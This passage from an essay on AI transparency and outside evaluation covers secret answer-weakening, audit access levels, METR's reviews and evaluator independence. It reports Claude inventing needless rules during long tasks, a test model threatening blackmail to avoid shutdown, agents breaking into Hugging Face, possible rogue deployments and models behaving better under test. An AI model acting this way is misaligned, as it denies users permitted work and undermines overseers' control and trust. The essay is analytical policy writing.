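Anthropic was entitled to refuse these requests, because a company may keep rivals from using its product against it even without a safety argument. According to the card, Anthropic feared that Fable would speed up other developers whose models were as dangerous as its own and who might have weaker safeguards. That fear is open to doubt, and Anthropic itself said it was unsure how severe the risk was. Commercial motives may also have played a part, since the card calls the first version a safeguard on "competitive use".

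Hiding the limit was different from refusing openly. Suppose an engineer at a small company asks Fable how to divide a training run among a thousand chips. If Fable refuses, she loses a minute and asks elsewhere, but if it gives her a subtly worse design, she may build it, spend a week looking for the fault, and conclude that her own idea was bad. The filter may also have mistaken her work for frontier development, and she could not complain about a mistake she did not know about.

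Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit. A bank doesn't tell a suspected fraudster which pattern gave him away, but it does tell him that it declined the payment, and it doesn't secretly send a different sum. Anthropic could likewise have announced each intervention while keeping the filter's rules secret, as it now does.

The general notice in the system card did not make up for this. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it would weaken some answers, and to its credit, the public learned enough to object. Goldman's article shows how quickly disclosure can work when readers can choose other products and the company is listening. But an affected user needed to know that the answer to her own request had been weakened. By the disclosure test, she was the smallest sufficient audience, and she could find out only if Anthropic told her.

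Making the refusals visible did not satisfy everyone. Willison thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying it to others, and so increase its lead. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a start-up that works on open-source AI, said in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Their complaint is about power, so telling users about the refusals does not resolve it.

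#### The accusations in November

The episode affected how people interpreted later faults. In November 2026 users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine learning projects. Levytam (2026) reported in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that the company blamed some of the trouble on "overcaution". Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said Claude may invent extra rules for itself during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had found this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. The company advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needed. Arbus also conceded that hiding the June limits had been a mistake.

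His explanation is plausible, and Claude has become worse by accident before. In a separate case, Anthropic changed its programming tool, Claude Code, on 26 March to make it more efficient, and the change discarded earlier reasoning that the model needed. But users may not be able to tell whether a bad answer comes from a software fault, an overcautious model or a deliberate limit. Before June, most customers would probably have assumed a fault. They now know that Anthropic was once willing to weaken answers in secret, and they cannot check for themselves that it has stopped.

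## Why outsiders should check developers' claims, and what they need to see

A customer who suspects that Claude is giving her weakened answers cannot find out for certain by using Claude, but someone with access to Anthropic's filters and records probably could. Most claims about the safety of a closed model also can't be checked without inside access, although anyone can check a few of the things developers announce.

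### A proof and a safety claim

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote them, and many come with proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A Lean proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for specialists to fill in, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem she cares about, and that the proof assumes nothing extra. She can then run the checker on her own computer and, unless it has a fault, trust the proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model or whether anyone involved was honest.

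The proof does not show whether the model worked without human help or how much the result cost, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for both.

A claim that a model is safe covers everything it might do for anyone, including in situations nobody has tried. Testers can only take a sample. If they try n requests, picked at random from those users really send, and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

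3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. A thousand clean tests therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion requests. Even that is too optimistic if an attacker chooses the requests, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. To judge whether it does, a tester needs to know how the developer trained it, and especially whether the training included similar tests.

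### The case for outside scrutiny

External scrutiny means that people a developer does not employ examine its models, evidence or conduct. The argument for it runs like this:

1. A developer holds most of the evidence about how dangerous its models are.
2. It gains when people read that evidence favourably.
3. Its own checks miss things.
4. Outsiders with access find some of what it missed.
5. Therefore the people at risk need outsiders to check the developer's claims, and it owes those outsiders enough access to do so.

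Developers hold most of the evidence. In autumn 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, investigated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evidence included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford's comment that the acceleration is visible only if you count these internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Testing every Claude model on sale would therefore not have revealed the acceleration.

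Developers benefit from favorable safety findings, but this does not mean that they lie. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked, so good news was valuable to it. A company also has reasons to be frank, since a hidden fault may do it more harm when it comes out. But most safety evidence is open to interpretation, and the employees who interpret it know that their company wants to release the model.

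Developers' own checks do miss problems. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and then revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks. To its credit, Anthropic reported this itself, but nobody outside could have warned it sooner.

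Outsiders have caught smaller mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in February 2026 and found that a missing survey answer had been counted as a "no". An error like that is easy to make and easy to overlook when the total is what everyone expected.

These premises show that access is useful, but the arguments from risk and power are needed to show that a developer owes it. People exposed to a danger have a claim to know about it, and where publishing the details would do harm, a competent evaluator may be the smallest audience that satisfies that claim.

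Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders already check consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than they check AI. They don't think publishing more would be a substitute for outside checks, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the comparison with company accounts doesn't depend on trusting them, because few investors would lend to a large company that let no outsider see its books.

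### Five kinds of scrutiny

Anyone with an account can do research through a developer's public service. According to a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, independent researchers have found new jailbreaks and weaknesses in how models handle less common languages. But this work can start only after a model is released. Researchers also test the model with all its filters in place, so a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without those filters.

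Red-teaming means attacking a system to make it fail, as Gray Swan did with Astra. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, since a more skilful attacker might have succeeded.

An evaluation is a planned measurement with set tasks and a scoring rule, so people can compare a model's score with an earlier model's. The non-profit SecureBio, for example, evaluates what models can do in biology. Red-teamers, by contrast, usually follow whatever looks promising.

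Outsiders can also review a developer's written argument that a risk is low. They may not run the model, but they read the evidence the developer cites, ask for what is missing, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This can expose a bad inference from good test results, which more testing would not.

An audit is the broadest of these. As Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its practices against relevant standards. Auditors look at the company as well as the model, because a model that passes every test can still be stolen, or cause harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

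### What evaluators get to see

The same test can justify very different conclusions for two evaluators, depending on what the developer let each of them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, and describes three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

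| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | The model did or did not do something when asked in certain ways |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the internal calculations, such as the probability of each possible word | Substantial | Whether a poor result is likely to come from weak ability or from a weak test |
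| AL3 | White-box: a full view of the calculations, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Whether the model has an ability that it does not normally display |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a small update or a model that poses little risk, and AL2 for a model that is much more capable than the last. AL3 suits a very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result.

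A little extra access can save evaluators a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate that rate, but one who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers could get it from a single request.

Evaluators often lack time even when they have access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In four days a team can run a test it has already built, but it will probably have no time to find out why a result looks odd.

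### How much confidence an audit can give

The access levels describe what an evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much everyone else can rely on an auditor's conclusions.

In an AAL-1 audit, described as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. An AAL-2 auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important.

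Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, so that the findings lapse when those conditions change. For example, an auditor's approval of a model's safeguards would lapse if the developer later replaced a filter.

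#### One claim at every level

Suppose Northgate, the invented company with the internal model Heron, says its public model gives beginners no useful help in making a dangerous virus.

With AL1 access, a biologist asks the model questions and grades its answers. Northgate might give her access to a version it has trained not to refuse. If the answers are useful, the claim is false. If they are poor, she can say only that the model did not help when asked in the ways she tried.

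With AL2 access, she can see the probability of each possible answer. She may find that the model usually gets a crucial question wrong but gives the right answer 30% of the time, so a user who asked five times would have an 83% chance of seeing the right answer at least once. She can also learn from Northgate's own test results which subjects it has not examined.

AL3 access lets an outside evaluator train the model briefly on ordinary biology texts and test it again. If its answers improve much more than such brief training could explain, it probably already had the knowledge. She can also look for internal signs that the model recognises her questions as a test. If the model still does badly after these checks, she can be fairly confident that it lacks the ability.

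Her findings apply to the model Northgate gave her. AAL-1 auditors would largely accept Northgate's statement that customers use the same model with every filter switched on. AAL-2 auditors would check company records and interview staff, and might discover that one group of business customers had no filter for six weeks. AAL-3 auditors might take records directly from Northgate's systems, while AAL-2 auditors would still rely on some files Northgate had selected. Only AAL-4 auditors could rule out that Northgate had forged the records or swapped the model. Since nobody can do that yet, even a good audit today depends partly on judging whether the company is honest.

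### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest so far to assessing several frontier developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

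METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made the deployment able to withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately. One important piece of evidence was a short statement about the models' architecture, which METR used to establish that none of them could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could not have established this limit as confidently through ordinary prompting. The limit made it more likely that someone reading the reasoning would notice a harmful plan.

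That evidence also goes out of date quickly. Six months later OpenAI released Astra, which does some of its reasoning without text, so an evaluator would have to examine the new design before repeating METR's conclusion. This is one reason METR prefers to assess a company at regular intervals, not just each model when it is released.

METR admits that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, since any of them could have left without the public knowing. But the pilot did produce comparable evidence from four competitors, which readers could not have assembled from the companies' system cards.

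METR (2026) also did research that needed no developer's permission. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students, about how much more value they created by using AI. The survey did not specifically target employees of the four developers. A survey like this can help show how people in many workplaces experience AI tools, but not what an unreleased model does for the few people allowed to use it.

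### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports that argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the passages it planned to remove. A reviewer who has both can judge whether the removed passages matter to the argument. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again from an unredacted copy, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version during the review.

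METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the clearest example of this kind of scrutiny. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR set out Anthropic's case and then assessed it, using non-public material and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

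METR objected that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Even if the conclusion is true, the weakness matters because a developer will probably use the same argument for its next model, which may be more dangerous.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", and rated the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Updates* lists separate reviews of the sections on these two risks, dated 20 October and 5 November. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's method in the October review but agreed that the risk was low.

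On the same day as the second review, METR published its investigation into the speed of Anthropic's progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks. METR also interviewed around 15 staff members. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

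This investigation shows what independent analysis can add to a company's own figures. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled. The two figures are compatible, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A company that published only the staff poll would have misled the public without stating anything false.

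METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. This supports giving evaluators deep access, because stopping earlier would have produced a different answer. It is also a reason for caution about the final answer, as METR acknowledges. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her own reading, that Anthropic had already passed the point of "dramatic acceleration" described in its safety policy.

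### Researchers without an invitation

All this work depended on a developer's consent. Most researchers don't have that consent, and until recently some risked punishment for testing models.

In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. Companies' terms of service often prohibited the methods such research needs, such as trying to get a model to break its rules, so a researcher who used them risked losing her account or being sued. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the group proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbour would be a promise not to close accounts. Both would cover only researchers who obeyed the law and reported faults responsibly.

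Developers have granted part of this. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered rewards for jailbreaks, but mostly to people they accept into a programme and for particular kinds of fault. A reward for breaking one filter does not protect a researcher who wants to study whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such research from copyright law. Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours in January 2026, which suggests that the problem remained.

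Such protection places little burden on a developer, because it reveals no weights or methods. The main difficulty is telling a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. The 2024 proposal deals with this by letting a company act against anyone who breaks the rules on reporting faults. The proposal would give independent researchers no more access than other customers have, but they would not need the developer to approve their questions.

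### Weak tests, leaks and a shortage of evaluators

The science of evaluation is immature, as evaluators themselves say. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI criticised studies of whether models scheme against their users. AISI found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and compared them to 1970s research that overestimated how well apes could use sign language. In one well-known experiment, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional manager's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and closed off the model's other options until it tried blackmail. They defend such work as a way to find out what a model can do, which is fair, but it doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in a real workplace.

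Ordinary safety scores can mislead too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. Making a question multiple-choice can change the results. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on a test of refusals but fail people who need help.

However, if tests are too unreliable for outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, they are also too unreliable for its developer to show that it is safe. Neither side can justify confident claims with such tests, or use their weakness as a reason to keep the other from examining the model. Some questions can also be answered without advanced science, such as by checking records to see whether a filter was working last winter. The main danger is that a favourable report based on a poor test can reassure people more than no report would.

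Developers also worry that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this could happen, even by accident. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may also be able to work out parts of its design. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

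Companies in other industries have long dealt with similar risks by giving auditors temporary accounts, logging what they open, and showing them the most sensitive papers in a guarded room. Structured access also keeps the weights on the developer's own computers. These measures take staff time and don't eliminate the risks, but they reduce them enough that the risks are a much stronger reason to control access than to refuse it.

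The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would miss whatever they had no time to read.

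Krell is right that six people cannot examine everything. Tax inspectors don't either, but they can still deter and detect cheating if companies cannot predict which accounts they will open. Six evaluators could do something similar if they chose their own samples and published a list of what they had not examined, though they could not honestly certify the whole company. The team's small size is also a poor reason to give it less access, because negotiating for each document would take up its limited time.

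### When an outsider's conclusion can replace disclosure

Airline passengers rely on inspectors to check an aircraft's maintenance records, and most would gain nothing from reading the records themselves. An evaluator's conclusion can similarly replace public disclosure when people mainly need to know the result and the details would help someone do harm. This applies, for example, to tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

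To judge an outside evaluation, readers need to know what the evaluator saw, what it asked for and didn't get, when it did the evaluation, and what change to the model would make the result out of date. Few of these facts would help a rival. SecureBio's disclosure that it had four days with Astra helped readers decide how much weight to give the result, and it revealed nothing about how OpenAI trained the model.

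People who have to act on the information themselves need more than an evaluator's conclusion. Users whose answers Fable secretly weakened, or a novelist who wants to object to the use of her book, need to know what happened in their own case, and a general assurance about the filter or the training data would not tell them.

Evaluators also cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator may find that a new model slightly raises the chance of an epidemic but greatly speeds up medical research. Whether the benefit justifies the risk is a political question, so the public needs to know both findings, not just a verdict that the model is "acceptable".

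METR's November investigation is a harder case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers can see METR's estimate but only part of the evidence behind it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote, "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work". He argued that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would show other companies how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR.

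He has a good reason to keep the details from competitors, and therefore from the public, but it does not apply to a second team of evaluators working under the same restrictions or to government officials with suitable clearance. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, so other experts might well reach a different estimate. If a second team independently examined the same records and also found that progress had roughly doubled, readers would have much better reason to believe it, without Anthropic's rivals learning anything new about how it was done.

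## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside evaluators

When a developer keeps its evidence secret, the public depends on the few evaluators who have seen it. Their report is worth much less if the developer can influence what they examine or what they publish. A developer may hold five powers over an outside evaluator:

1. choosing the evaluator
2. paying it
3. setting the scope of its work
4. deciding which staff and records it can reach
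5. deciding what it may publish

An outside evaluator is independent to the extent that the developer doesn't control who is chosen, how they are paid, what they can see and what they can publish. Giving up one of these powers may achieve little if the developer keeps the others. For example, a developer can let an evaluator publish everything it finds and still keep embarrassing records secret by denying the evaluator access to them.

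NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that independent evaluations have proved necessary in other fields, but warned that pressure to be more transparent can make a company's internal reviews less rigorous.

### How auditors and drug trials became more independent

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing both kinds of business. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that its accounts had overstated its profits and left out large debts.

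A company that chooses its own evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Auditors call one way of doing this opinion shopping. Suppose three of ten honest firms would approve a company's accounts and seven would not. If the company privately asks all ten for their views and then hires one of the three, the public sees only the approval.

A company can also defeat an audit by controlling the records. The books of the Italian dairy company Parmalat listed nearly €4 billion in a Bank of America account, but in 2003 the money turned out not to exist. Someone at Parmalat had forged the bank's letter confirming the balance, and the auditor had believed it.

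The US Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At a listed American company, a committee of directors from outside management now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge must be replaced after five years. Executives break the law if they mislead or pressure the auditor. A public board inspects the audit firms, and listed companies fund most of its work through a compulsory fee. A separate rule, meant to deter companies from shopping for a favorable audit opinion, requires a company that changes auditors to announce it within four business days and report any recent disagreements over the accounts.

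Drug trials show why scope and publication matter. A company can make a new painkiller look better by comparing it with too small a dose of a rival drug. The doctors may run the trial honestly and still reach a misleading result, because the sponsor chose the comparison.

The company that made Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. She found all four equivalent. A medical journal planned to publish her article in January 1995, but her contract required the company's consent, and the company refused. The article did not appear until April 1997, and patients meanwhile kept paying more for Synthroid.

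Such refusals can distort a whole field. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration against the journal literature. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 had been written up as if they were positive, and only 3 were reported accurately.

Leading medical journals announced in 2001 that they would reject studies whose sponsors could block publication. From 2005 they also required researchers to register a trial publicly before recruiting patients, so that others would notice if the results never appeared. A 2007 American law required companies to post the results of many trials, generally within a year of the trial ending.

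Companies still pay for most audits and drug trials, but these reforms took some decisions away from the managers who had the most to lose from a bad result, and made other decisions harder to hide. A frontier developer could do both by having its outside directors hire the evaluators and by announcing every evaluation before it starts.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate.

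The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reported in October. They noticed gaps in the records and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from incomplete evidence.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that a fear of deterring developers from inviting investigators after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

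Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI demanded a softer verdict. But the investigators already had a reason to soften it, because they knew that another developer might read the report before deciding whether to let them in. Even a change of tone can matter. Suppose an inquiry found that monitoring at Northgate, an invented company, missed an attack for three days. The report could say "the monitoring failed for three days" or "the monitoring did not raise an alert in the initial period", but a busy legislator would probably take only the first seriously.

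The investigators' worry was reasonable, since a harsh report that leads other companies to refuse access could leave the public knowing less. But the worry exists only because developers can refuse. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not the airline agrees, so its staff don't need the airline's goodwill.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood did the work. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". That criticism is fair, but a fuller study would have required more people and more days, and OpenAI controlled how long the researchers could stay.

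### September's pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal models, records or staff. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI also endorsed their "editorial independence".

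Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so a pre-release test could not have caught it. Outsiders who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of it, or how staff respond to an alarm.

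More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out their terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. Reuters later counted more than 200 signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Seth Lazar, the philosopher who argues that those who govern others owe them an explanation. The letter has five conditions:

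- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and evidence, the access they had and the terms they worked under. The developer may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to its board.
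- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing. Evaluators need funding that will continue after a bad report.
- Evaluators should have access equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

These conditions limit four of the five powers, but developers can still choose which evaluators to admit. Requiring several evaluators makes opinion shopping harder. Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, that would gain access and funding if developers accepted the terms. That is a reason to examine each condition separately, but most resemble rules that auditors already follow.

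Apollo Research followed with *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. It warned that embedding evaluators might "not amount to much" if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when deciding what to build. It proposed that evaluators try to prove each of a developer's specific safety claims right or wrong.

By then President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Independent evaluation was one of its four measures, but the one-page document didn't specify how to carry out the evaluations, so a company could honour it while keeping all five powers.

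### The argument over publication

Before these promises, OpenAI had kept considerable control over evaluators' reports. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers, OpenAI said that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Outsiders could publish freely about released models they had tested on their own, but not about models they had tested for OpenAI before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check whether a report reveals a secret, but it is harder to see why a communications team, whose job is to protect the company's image, should approve it.

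The new promises did not end this immediately. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. To keep secrets from reaching rivals, the companies considered having staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in its talks with some evaluators.

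Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

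Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently is somewhat persuasive, since a newcomer may not recognise what is sensitive. But a newcomer is also the evaluator least able to resist pressure, because it has no reputation yet and needs the contract. A right to approve the whole report goes much further than dealing with inexperience requires, since a right to remove secrets would be enough.

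One recent case did not fit OpenAI's account of its standard practice. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. According to the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators, unlike in some earlier work, could not independently disclose its redactions. The evaluators had agreed to these terms before the September promises and said they expected more transparency in future.

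Evaluators may also censor themselves, which redaction rules can't do much to prevent. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. He and Balesni had also led the 2025 paper that warned developers not to lose the ability to read their models' reasoning.

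Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

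OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

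Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI did not describe the violations, partly because it usually keeps employment matters private, and the three researchers can't prove what someone told them in a meeting. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them than against others.

The effect on evaluators is the same whichever account is right. Evaluators need employees to tell them what the records leave out, and an engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may decide to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this fear, and protect its secrets better, by giving staff a written list of what they may share with an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

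### The agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo and Transluce, which study AI risks and behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. Anthropic had said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

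| | Chosen by | Payment | Scope | Staff and records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI | None, under METR's usual policy | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward; METR sets priorities within it | Half-trained versions, samples of training and test records, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Not reported | Four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Relevant code, data and training records; employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
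| Transluce | OpenAI | Not reported | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | Findings, but no results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not reported | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and correct training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some lessons for the public |
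| Faculty | Anthropic | Not reported | Not announced | Under discussion | Under discussion |

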